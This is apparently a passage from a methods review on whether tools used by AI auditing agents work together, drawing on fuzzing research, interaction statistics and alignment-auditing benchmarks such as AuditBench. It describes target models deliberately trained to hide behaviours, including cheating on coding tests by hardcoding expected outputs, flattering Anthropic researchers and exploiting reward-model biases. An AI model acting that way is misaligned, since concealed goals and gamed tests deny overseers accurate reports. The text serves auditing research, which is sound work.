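In one case from software security, joint use did find more than pooling. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would send the program down a particular path. A fuzzer is fast but can't get past a check for one exact number. Symbolic execution can work out the number, but the paths through a program multiply so quickly that it soon has too many to follow.

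*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) combines fuzzing with symbolic execution. It fuzzes a program until the fuzzer stops making progress, then uses selective symbolic execution to find inputs that get past the obstacle, and returns them to the fuzzer. One test program first requires a "mode" number, and only two of about 4 billion possible values, 13980 and 809110, are useful. The fuzzer got stuck there almost immediately. Symbolic execution found the two values, and the fuzzer continued until it reached another such check. After three of these handoffs, about two and a quarter hours after starting, the system crashed the program.

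Of 126 programs from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, fuzzing alone crashed 68 and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Both methods crashed 13 of the same programs, so pooling the two sets gives $68 + 16 - 13 = 71$. The system that combined the methods crashed 77, including all 71.

| What the combined system's 77 crashes are compared with | Programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
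| Best single method | 68 | +9 |
| Union of the separate results | 71 | +6 |
| Independence baseline | 75.4 | +1.6 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 84 | −7 |

(The last two rows assume that no program crashes when nobody tests it, so $p_0$ is zero.)

Six crashes required both methods, but the interaction effect is negative (−7 of 126 programs, or −5.6 points) because the overlap of 13 programs outweighs that gain. The independence baseline is also misleading here because it assumes an overlap of 8.6 programs instead of 13, which hides most of the gain. Only the union baseline gives the right gain, and Stephens and colleagues could calculate the union because they recorded which programs each method had crashed.

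They also traced how the extra crashes happened. The fuzzer got stuck on 41 programs, and symbolic execution produced useful new inputs for 13 of them. Using those inputs, the fuzzer crashed 9 more programs. Symbolic execution alone had crashed 3 of those 9, which leaves 6 crashes due to synergy.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, but unequal effort probably doesn't explain the result. In both the fuzzing test and the combined test, each program had four processor cores for up to 24 hours of fuzzing. The combined test also had 64 cores for symbolic execution, shared among all the programs, which added about 13% to the number of fuzzing cores. The pooled results also use the computing resources of both methods, though the description of the experiments gives no core count for symbolic execution alone. That baseline also used a different symbolic execution engine, which explored each program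 from the beginning. More fuzzing probably wouldn't close the gap, since the six extra crashes were in programs where the fuzzer had stopped making progress.

### How many runs it takes

Because an investigator agent's results vary from run to run, its success rates are only estimates. Suppose that researchers run an agent 16 times on one target in each of the four conditions, and that it succeeds about 40% of the time. Each success rate has a variance of $0.4 \times 0.6 / 16$, or 0.015. The interaction effect combines four of them, so its 95% interval is

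$$\pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{4 \times 0.015} = \pm 0.48$$

or ±48 percentage points. On a single target, even a large interaction would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging over 56 targets, the number in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, divides this by $\sqrt{56}$ and gives about ±6 points. The interval will be somewhat narrower if the agent nearly always succeeds on some targets and nearly always fails on others, because chance matters less there.

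This is a coarse test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points, researchers would need about 54 runs per target in each condition, or 12,000 in all. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, with equal numbers in each condition, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. Here, a main effect would be the effect of one tool averaged over conditions with and without the other. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes $4^2$, or 16, times as much data.

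This rule can be applied to the Lean study, which reports 95% intervals only for main effects. The average effect of search is 6.8 points, with an interval of about ±3.2. The interval for its interaction with feedback should be about twice as wide, so the estimate of −11.1 has an interval of roughly −18 to −5 and is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that drafts interfere with feedback is much weaker. Drafts raised success by 3.9 points without feedback and lowered it by 2.0 points with it, but by the same reasoning the 2.0-point drop has an interval of about ±4, so it could be chance.

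Comparing joint use with the union baseline is more relevant than estimating $I$, and it is also more precise because it requires three conditions instead of four. If each tool succeeds on 40% of runs and joint use only matches the union, the interval for the difference is about ±31 percentage points for one target and ±4 points across 56 targets.

All these intervals assume that runs are independent, and they apply only to the targets tested. Researchers usually hope that the result will apply to other models as well, but a pair of tools may work well together on some targets and badly on others. If the true interaction varies between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval over 56 targets grows from ±6 to ±8. The 56 targets also share only 14 behaviours, and if the interaction depended entirely on the behaviour, with the same standard deviation, the interval would be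 ±12.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard-error formulas for data with such clusters and for comparisons that use the same test items in each condition. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, which would widen an interval of ±6 points to ±19.

When there is only one run per target, researchers can still count the targets on which joint use and pooling disagree. In the software test, joint use won all six disagreements. If each method were equally likely to win a disagreement, one of them would win all six about 3% of the time. In the example with 20 targets, joint use won four disagreements and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 38% of the time. A researcher who saw that result would need more targets before claiming synergy.

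### Equal effort in every condition

The second attempt that pooling allows can produce a positive interaction without any synergy. If every run succeeds half the time, whichever tools the agent has, a merged pair of runs succeeds 75% of the time. Researchers who treated that pair as the joint result and compared it with single runs would get

$$I = 75 - 50 - 50 + 50 = +25 \text{ points}$$

from two tools that do nothing. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case, because it treats detection sets as fixed.

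Giving every condition the same total effort solves the problem. Let $q_0$, $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the chances that one run fails on a given target with neither tool, with A, and with B, and allow two independent runs in every condition. The pure union fails only if one run with A and one with B both fail, so

$$I = q_A^2 + q_B^2 - q_A q_B - q_0^2$$

If neither tool causes interference, $q_A$ and $q_B$ are no larger than $q_0$. Let A be the tool that fails more often. Then $q_B^2 \le q_A q_B$, so $I \le q_A^2 - q_0^2 \le 0$. A pure union therefore again can't give a positive interaction on any target, or on average over many targets.

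In practice, an investigator with both tools makes one long run instead of two short ones. Suppose the long run has 100 tool calls, and two investigators with one tool each have 50. The long run may succeed where both short runs fail because some investigations take more than 50 calls. For example, suppose investigators find 10% of targets with 50 calls to A, 50% with 100 calls to A, and 10% with 50 calls to B. Pooling the two short runs would find at most 20% of targets, while an investigator with both tools could find 50% by spending all 100 calls on A. This would beat the pooled results at equal total effort, but it wouldn't be synergy because B contributed nothing. The independence baseline has the same weakness in toxicology, where, according to *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, it can make a toxin appear to interact with itself.

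Joint use therefore has to beat every way of dividing the effort between separate uses, including giving all of it to one tool. A reasonable minimum is six conditions, with A alone and B alone each tested at 50 and 100 calls, and no tool and both tools tested at 100. If money is short, the no-tool condition is the one to drop, since neither the union baseline nor the comparison with the best single tool uses it.

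Equal effort also depends on what the researchers count. Sheshadri and colleagues stop each run after 25,000 tokens, but the limit excludes tool outputs, and some of their tools use a second model to write many prompts and return all the answers. Two agents can therefore write the same amount while reading very different amounts of evidence. Researchers would do better to record tool calls, text read and total compute as well, and to check whether the result changes when they equalize one of these instead of tokens written.

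Joint use and the pooled reports should also get the same number of guesses. If each investigator may submit ten predictions and one correct prediction is enough, two merged reports contain 20 guesses, while joint use gets only 10. Limiting the separate investigators to five each would make the comparison fair. Even with these controls, joint use could do better just because the investigator has a second kind of output to think about, whatever it contains. Ruling that out takes a further control, such as sham outputs.

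## Testing whether information passed between the tools

An investigator with two tools may beat the pooled results of using each tool separately, even if neither tool's output improved the use of the other. Extra effort can produce this gain, and a limit on tool calls doesn't control for all of it, because the investigator can still reason longer between calls. Adding a tool also changes the prompt. An agent told about a detector of suspicious features may question the model more suspiciously in ordinary chat, even if it never calls the detector.

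The investigator may also combine two weak clues at the end. Suppose one auditor uses chat and can't tell whether a target lies about beekeeping, tides or stamps, while another uses a sparse autoencoder and can't tell whether the subject is beekeeping, gardening or insects. If each may name only one subject, both will probably be wrong, but anyone who reads both sets of notes will pick beekeeping. Combining the notes therefore works better than pooling the auditors' answers. But neither tool changed how anyone used the other, so two separate teams could get the same gain by comparing notes after they finish.

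### Rerunning the audit with the exchange cut off

In the example with 20 targets, pooling finds 12, while joint use finds 11 of those 12 and 4 new ones. Researchers can rerun the audit in altered forms to investigate what produced the 4 new finds.

The researchers should first repeat the original condition, in which the investigator switches freely between the tools. The 4 new targets come from a single set of runs, so some may have been found by luck. If the investigator finds each of the 8 targets outside the pool half the time, one set of runs will find about 4, and a repeat will find only about 2 of those same 4. Without the repeat, even a control that had no effect would seem to lose about half of the new finds. The rest of this example assumes that the repeat finds all 4 again.

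In the next condition, one copy of the investigator uses only A, another uses only B, and neither sees the other's output. A third copy then reads both logs and writes the final predictions without calling any tools. If the third copy does as well as the investigator does under free exchange, weighing the evidence together is enough to explain the gain. If it finds no more than the pool, the investigator probably needed to see one tool's output while it could still respond by using the other.

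*Pando* uses a related design. Every agent gets the same ten questions and the target's answers, and some agents also get one interpretability method's output on those questions. Because the questions are fixed, agents can't improve their results through the extra effort of asking better ones. Tool output also can't change what they ask, so the design rules out handoffs.

In the third condition, the investigator keeps both tools, but every call to A returns sham output, which is A's output for a different target. This keeps the prompt, the number of calls and the amount of text about the same, but removes A's information about the target. If the investigator still finds the target, the finding didn't depend on that information.

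| Condition (constructed numbers) | Found of the 12 pooled targets | Found of the 4 new targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exchange, repeated | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Tools isolated, logs read together at the end | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Both tools, but A's output is a sham | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Most of the drop from 15 to 8 would happen even without synergy, because removing A shrinks the pool from 12 targets to the 7 that B finds. The column for new targets is more informative. If the isolated tools and the sham condition each find a different one of the 4 new targets, then weighing the clues at the end explains one, and extra effort or the changed prompt explains the other. Finding the remaining 2 requires A's real output during the investigation.

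This doesn't show which way the information went. The investigator may have used A's output to decide how to use B, or B's output to decide where to point A. Reversing the order can distinguish these. In one version the investigator makes all its calls to A before any to B, and in the other it makes all its calls to B first. In the beekeeping case, the investigator can ask about beekeeping only if it sees the features before it has used up its questions.

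If the two targets turn up only when A comes first, the information went from A to B. If they turn up in both orders, each tool's results can guide the use of the other. If they turn up in neither order, the investigator may need to alternate repeatedly between the tools, as the system built by Stephens and colleagues did with fuzzing and symbolic execution.

In a last control, the investigator has only tool B and starts with a one-sentence note of what A found, such as "features related to beekeeping are unusually active". If it finds the 2 targets, it needed A's finding but not access to A, and separate teams could get the same benefit if the first passed on a note before the second started. If it misses them, the note may have left out something important, or the investigator may have needed to consult A again. The investigator might also do better with the note than with access to A,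 because raw tool output can be long and distracting. The note should be written by someone who has used only A and doesn't know the answer, since a researcher who knows it could easily give away more than A revealed.

### What makes a good sham

Output from another target is realistic, but it can mislead. If it shows features about tide tables, the investigator will waste time asking about tides, which will make A's real output look more valuable than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing the sham condition with B alone. They can also take the sham output from the same model before anyone implanted the behaviour, as Cywiński and colleagues did for their secret-keeping models.

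The sham should also resemble the real output in every respect except the one under test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares sets of labelled features with random sets that have the same number of features and the same spread across layers, so that only the connection to the concept differs.

A sham tool sometimes works as well as the real one. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes an audit that uses a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model has gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers replaced the autoencoder's learned features with the same number of random directions (32,768) and kept about 50 active at a time. The audit still detected the fine-tuning. They tried only one random set, but the result suggests the detection didn't depend on anything the autoencoder had learned.

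Researchers can also apply the same tool to a randomized network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the method on a network with the same architecture and random weights, although it says that correcting for false findings exposed this way is a low bar.

Studies of this kind should score the investigator's accuracy, not confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models written explanations of household energy forecasts. Over 2,730 judgments, the explanations made the models more confident but didn't improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. An agent that becomes more confident in a finding after a second tool "confirms" it may also be responding to the presence of more text rather than to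 what the text says.

### Tools that agents call but don't need

An agent can call a tool and then answer correctly without having needed it. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, measured how often this happens with DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images. Both write and run code, for example to crop a picture or do a calculation, and use the result in their reasoning. They worked on 15 sets of problems involving photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics. Guo and colleagues compared the normal agents with four alternatives:

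- In the tool-free condition, the prompt forbids the same agent to write code.
- The pure-text reasoner is a separate model, trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's but without any tool calls.
- In the format-only condition, the researchers take a finished run, keep the agent's code, blank out the result, and have the agent answer again.
- In the result-only condition, they keep the result and delete the code.

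The tool-free agent or the pure-text reasoner also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those that Thyme did. Only the agents with tools solved the remaining 6.8% and 4.0%. This tool-only share was under 1% on one text recognition test, but on a hard mathematics test it was 25.7% for DeepEyesV2 and 19.8% for Thyme.

These percentages may understate how useful the tools are, because the side without tools got two attempts at each problem, one of them by a different model. If only the tool-free agent's attempt is counted, the published breakdown implies that about 15% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 9% of Thyme's were on problems the agent failed without tools, though some of that is probably chance variation between runs. Thyme also solved about 17,000 problems but called a tool on only 804, so most of its overlap comes from problems where it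 used no tool. DeepEyesV2 called tools on about 28,000 problems, so its results are more informative.

| Problems on which the agent called a tool | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with tools and without | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with tools and without | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

For both agents, having tools fixed about as many answers as it spoiled.

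Guo and colleagues then had another model judge what each run gained from its tool, and people checked a random 40% of the judgments. In about half of DeepEyesV2's runs with tools, the result mainly repeated what the agent had already concluded. These redundant confirmations made up 63.6% of runs on text recognition, 56.6% on charts and 47.7% on mathematics. On photographs, most calls failed or contributed nothing. In about 27% of all runs, the tool supplied new and correct information that the agent used, but the tool-free agent also solved 59.7% of those problems. The judge classed most of Thyme's calls as real contributions and few as redundant, yet the tool-free version of Thyme also solved 79.4% of the problems where it found a real contribution.

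The edits affected the two agents differently. DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% on a chart test with its normal tools, 87.1% when it kept its code but lost the results, and 80.2% when it kept the results but lost the code. Thyme's answers changed least when it kept the results, though the two edits differed little. A blank result is an imperfect sham because an agent that writes out a calculation in code has already done part of the reasoning. Deleting the code creates a different problem, since the agent then receives a number or picture with no indication of where it came from.

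The study's methods transfer to interpretability better than its percentages do. Researchers can turn a tool off and list the targets that only the agent with the tool finds, or keep a tool call but blank out its result. In interpretability, far fewer targets might be found both with and without the tool, because an agent that only chats with a target can't see its activations, whereas the image agents could already see the pictures their tools processed. Each agent also had only a code interpreter, so the study doesn't test whether one tool made another work better. To test that in an audit, researchers would have to replace a tool's result and let the agent continue from that point. Editing a finished run wouldn't be enough, because the result may change the agent's next call.

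### What run logs can show

A run log records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. It is evidence that information passed from tool A to tool B if a hypothesis first appears just after A's result and changes the next call to B. Anthropic's bottled-water run fits this pattern.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes a systematic way to read logs. It studies agents that answer questions using a simulator, and changes only how the simulator's report reaches them. In one case, where the key fact is a pH of 2.751, the researchers search every tool result for that number to see whether the agent received it, and then check whether the agent answered with it. They test their conclusions by intervening at the stage where the answer seems to go wrong. An auditor could search for "beekeeping" in the same way to separate runs in which the tool never produced the clue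 from runs in which the agent ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignore such clues.

The order of events still doesn't prove that the tool's result caused the next call, because the agent may have been about to ask the same question anyway. Claude Opus models could guess the cause of the Russian reply without the tool that had suggested it, and Karvonen and colleagues found the same for three other published cases. In one of these, the model ignored a wrong result from a calculator because it had already worked out the answer.

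Researchers can test the link by restarting the agent many times from just before A's result, sometimes giving it the real result and sometimes a sham. If the agent asks about beekeeping next in 18 of 20 restarts with the real result and in 1 of 20 with the sham, the result clearly changed what it did. If the numbers were 18 and 15, the agent would usually have asked about beekeeping anyway. These restarts need to run for only a few calls, so they use much less compute than whole audits.

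An agent's own account of why it made a tool call is weaker evidence. The agent may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice, or leave out one that did. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves, so there was no sign that they had special access to their own workings. An agent that explains its choice of tool may likewise be guessing from a log that anyone can read.

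### When the answer is already published

Some studies ask agents to rediscover known results, which avoids the need for hidden behaviours. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what particular attention heads and other components do in six tasks that researchers had already analysed. The agent could use the logit lens, look at attention patterns and patch activations. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones, and by that measure the agent did fairly well.

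Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude, without any tools, about the task in Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 example, which is to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Claude listed the attention heads involved and what each type does. A reader would not have suspected memorization from the experiments, because Claude had never mentioned recognizing the task, had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and had made mistakes in its explanations. On another task, Claude said it didn't know the research but still guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

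If an agent can recall or guess the answer whichever tool it has, the test can miss synergy, because joint use has little room to beat the pooled results. Recall could also create false synergy if seeing both outputs helps the agent recognize a famous example. Auditing games have the same problem once researchers publish them. For example, an agent trained after 2025 may have read about the model that adds chocolate to recipes.

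Scoring agents by their agreement with published analyses can also penalize correct answers. One such analysis had labelled an attention head in a small model a "previous-token" head, which should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported this would have lost marks.

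To see how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions of the same results:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled}$$

Accuracy changed little at lower values of $\alpha$ and fell substantially above 0.7, so Claude was using the results to some extent. Accuracy may have held at lower values because Claude relied on memory, or because enough of the real pattern survived the scrambling. Scrambling works as a sham whose strength can be adjusted. Haklay and colleagues applied it to all the tools, but researchers could test a handoff by scrambling only the attention patterns and checking whether the agent then chose worse patching experiments.

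They also ran a one-shot version, which is close to the isolation control. Claude received output from all the tools at once, with randomly chosen inputs for patching, and couldn't run further experiments. It did about as well as the agent, which averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Taken at face value, this means that letting earlier results guide later experiments added nothing. But the score measured agreement with answers that Claude partly knew, which could hide a real difference. The agent had tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences, such as ones about companies instead of people, and this didn't count toward its score.

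## Audits that added or removed tools

Several groups have given the same investigator agent different sets of tools and counted how often it succeeds. In the largest of these experiments, AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools on 56 target models. Each set contains chat and at most one other tool, so the results are informative about what each tool adds to chat and about interference, but the experiment did not test two added tools together.

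### What each tool adds to chat

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They first fine-tuned the model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained it not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on cleaned-up answers or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalizes the original confessions. KTO produced the more secretive models.

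Three of the 12 added tools are "scaffolded", meaning a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the answers together.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate over 896 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
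| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

(In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation.)

These rates come from a corrected version of the study. A bug in the KTO data had caused some target models to end their answers with an invented user message, so the researchers retrained those models and reran the experiments. Their March 2026 post gives the older figures, including about 37% for chat alone.

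The averages hide large differences between kinds of target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs for the two groups of document-trained models, which implies only about 31% for the conversation-trained ones. The five tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training. On KTO models, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. On conversation-trained KTO models, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Two tools that look complementary on one kind of target may therefore interfere with each other on another.

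AuditBench tested agents with chat alone and with chat plus one other tool, but never with the other tool alone. Adding text completion with scaffolding to chat raised the result from 35.5% to 58.0%, but it is unknown how much that tool would find without chat.

Text completion helped the agent only with scaffolding, in which a second model wrote the prompts. The scaffold may help mainly by making the agent collect more samples, rather than through synergy between the prompt writer and text completion. One call to the scaffolded tool can return 100 answers of up to 128 tokens each, or 12,800 tokens in total, and none of these count toward the agent's limit of 25,000. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, agents never called it.

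A useful control would be a prompt writer that sends 100 ordinary chat messages. If an agent with that tool also reached 58%, text completion would have contributed nothing. Text completion probably does help on document-trained models, because continuing a document is close to their training task. But scaffolded prefilling and user persona sampling score within about six points of it overall, so much of the gain may come from the number of samples.

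### Petri's gains and losses

Petri expands short instructions into conversations with a target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of its 106 default instructions three times on every target and had a judge model score the conversations for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Their investigator could read summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations, open the full transcripts, and still chat with the target.

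With Petri's reports, the agent succeeded on about 41 fewer of its 896 runs than with chat alone. Its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 of 64 on models that withhold information from users who might harm animals. Both changes are far too large to be chance, but they almost cancel, so nearly all the net loss comes from the other 12 behaviours.

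This is evidence of different coverage, and it suggests running one agent with Petri and one without it, then merging their findings. But some of the benefit would come from having a second attempt. The table gives estimates of what two pooled runs would find, assuming that the four models with each behaviour are equally hard.

| Two pooled runs (estimated from the published counts) | Defers to users | Protects animals | Average |
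|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, twice | 46.1% | 99.6% | 72.8% |
| Chat and Petri, twice | 87.1% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| One run of each | 73.6% | 97.4% | 85.5% |

Even for two behaviours with such a clear contrast, one run of each agent beats two runs with Petri by only about one point. But the assumption favours repeated runs. If the agent with Petri always succeeds on some of these models and always fails on others, running it again adds nothing, and the mixed pair has a larger advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues list success rates for individual targets in their appendix, which could be used to check the estimate.

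Petri's default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its reports may well miss the animal welfare behaviour. That gap can't explain why the agent got worse at finding the behaviour, because the agent could have ignored the reports and found it through chat. The agent seems to have done worse because reading the summaries changed how it used chat. In the logs, runs that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as runs with chat alone. Half of the runs that read them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the agent almost never raised without it. The summaries didn't count toward the token limit, so the agent seems to have had room for more chat.

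An agent can also misread an accurate report. One target becomes far more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries describe the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy and missed the actual behaviour.

Researchers could test whether the reports caused the agent to neglect chat by giving it Petri's summaries of the original Llama model. If it still missed the animal welfare behaviour, the cause would be having to read 50 summaries, regardless of their content. One remedy might be to have the agent chat and write down its predictions before it opens the summaries. It could then add to these predictions without losing what it had already found.

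Honesty steering lowered the agent's score more than Petri did. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, the agent scored 11 points below chat alone with steering and 5 points below with Petri. This may be partly because the agent could not avoid steering. The steering tool replaced the ordinary chat tool, so every question returned both a normal answer and a steered one, which could contain false leads.

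### Features that told the agent what to ask

The best-documented candidate for synergy in AuditBench involves a sparse autoencoder. One document-trained target responds sceptically to AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with the target identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for an agent that also had the autoencoder's features. The second agent saw features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, then questioned the target about AI policy until the target showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

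By Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, a gap this large in either direction would arise about 1.5% of the time if the features made no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from 672 comparisons (12 tools on 56 targets), and several gaps of this size could arise by chance among that many. Chance is a less likely explanation here because, in the logs, the agent's questions followed the subject of the features.

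The features can help without there being any synergy. The agent may have been able to name the behaviour from the features alone, in which case the chat only confirmed it. If the features alone are enough with probability $t$, then pooling that attempt with a separate chat run succeeds with probability

$$1 - \tfrac{15}{16}(1-t)$$

The joint rate of 50% is higher only if $t$ is below about 47%. That isn't a safe assumption, because the agent gets ten predictions. An agent that sees a cluster of features about AI regulation can guess that the model opposes regulation, guess that it favours regulation, and still have eight predictions left.

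Sheshadri and colleagues tested tool output without an investigator, to compare versions of a tool using few resources. In their single-turn test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the output and makes ten predictions without talking to the target. In their strong-evidence test, a judge that knows the answer decides whether each piece of output reveals the behaviour or points to the right subject closely enough for follow-up to find it. A target that passes the strong-evidence test but fails the single-turn test is a good place to look for synergy with chat, because the output is useful but still needs follow-up.

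The single-turn test is only a rough substitute for the missing condition. Its sparse autoencoder features came from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent's version of the tool used 50 prompts. The guesser also answered immediately, while the agent had 25,000 tokens to think. If the guesser failed where the agent succeeded, the extra features or the extra thinking could be the reason. The autoencoder may also work better on the anti-regulation target than on a new model, because that target was one of 12 models the researchers used to tune their tools, including the filter that selects which features the agent sees.

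A fairer test would need very few resources. Researchers could give an agent the full output from all 50 prompts, the usual token limit and no chat, and run it 16 times on this target. They could also leave chat on and replace the features with those of a different target. If the agent succeeded on 2 runs in the first condition and 1 in the second, the case for synergy would be strong.

This would still be a poor reason to adopt a sparse autoencoder. On the same target, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The last two don't need access to activations. An auditor who already had one of them would gain almost nothing on this target by adding the autoencoder, however well it worked with chat.

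Another case in AuditBench shows a larger effect, and shows more clearly how one tool's output guided the use of another. The target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent with chat alone rarely identified this, and none of the activation tools helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the milder secrecy training. When made to write the user's side of a conversation, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from various AI companies and compared the target's answers.

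The invented users show who triggers the behaviour but not what the behaviour is, so the agent had good reason to return to chat. A guesser allowed ten predictions might still identify the behaviour without chat. The researchers also tested plain user persona sampling in the single-turn format, but a matching test would have to use the scaffolded version's output.

Handoffs like these often fail. One target cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating. In their post, Sheshadri and colleagues say that forming the right hypothesis can require combining the outputs of tools, and that agents sometimes fail to do this.

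### Removing tools from the 2025 investigator

The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had chat, training-data search and interpretability tools, and played the auditing game that three of four human teams had won earlier that year. Its developers found that it tended to fixate on early ideas within a single run. They added an outer agent to combine many runs, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%.

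Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on the work say that this outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 75% of the time:

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

The outer agent's 42% is well below that, presumably because it had to recognize the right report among several wrong ones. The improvement over single runs shows that combining repeated attempts is useful. All the copies had the same tools, so the improvement doesn't show whether one tool made another work better.

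The developers also ran the agent with some of its tools removed. They describe interpretability tools and data search as key to winning. *When AI Snitches*, a commentary by the software company Maxim AI, says that success depends on having interpretability tools "or" search. This could easily be read to mean that either kind of tool is enough, which would make them substitutes. Boyer's notes say, more carefully, that one or the other "seems necessary", and give 44% as the highest success rate for any set of tools.

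An agent that needs at least one of two tools may be using them as substitutes or in synergy. Suppose the agent never wins when it has neither tool and wins 44% of the time with both. If it wins 40% of the time with each tool alone, the second tool adds little and the two look like substitutes. If it wins 5% of the time with each alone, pooling those wins would give at most 10%, so the 44% would be strong evidence of synergy.

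The agent's sparse autoencoder provides better evidence for substitution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain that the 2025 agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents about reward models. They suggest that the autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search for those documents. If so, the two tools led to the same evidence, and one could largely replace the other. That would apply only to an autoencoder trained on the incriminating text, which an outside auditor would seldom have.

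### Search and a natural-language autoencoder together

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a joint test when they returned to this game with a new agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose that model because it didn't know about the published game. They gave the agent different combinations of chat, data search, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which puts activations into words. They trained both autoencoders on general text, without the invented documents. A run counted as a win if the agent established in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

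| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

The sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which the NLA could express. In a typical successful audit without data access, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and read a description like "known reward model biases". The NLA mainly helped the agent connect habits that chat had already revealed to their common cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

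Chat seems to elicit the symptom here, and the NLA seems to explain it, but the NLA didn't always need the symptom. When the researchers applied it to nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?", its descriptions sometimes named the invented study outright. The researchers could measure what chat contributes by giving an agent the NLA's output on a fixed set of general prompts but no way to question the target.

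The experiment tested search and the NLA separately, together, and with neither available, so it can be used to check whether the two tools interact. In the row with only pretraining text, using both showed no benefit. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction from that strategy. The NLA could also lead to wins when there was nothing to search, so the two tools look like substitutes here.

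In the row with all the data, agents with both tools won more often than agents with search alone. This doesn't show that they would beat the pooled results of separate runs with each tool. If search alone won 20% of the time and the NLA alone 30% (constructed numbers), at least one of two separate runs would win 44% of the time, so an agent with both tools would have to win more often than that at equal effort. Because there is only one target, the success rates in the three conditions are enough for this comparison, without the list of targets that a larger benchmark would require. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report the comparison, and they let each run continue until the agent submitted its report, so effort may have differed too.

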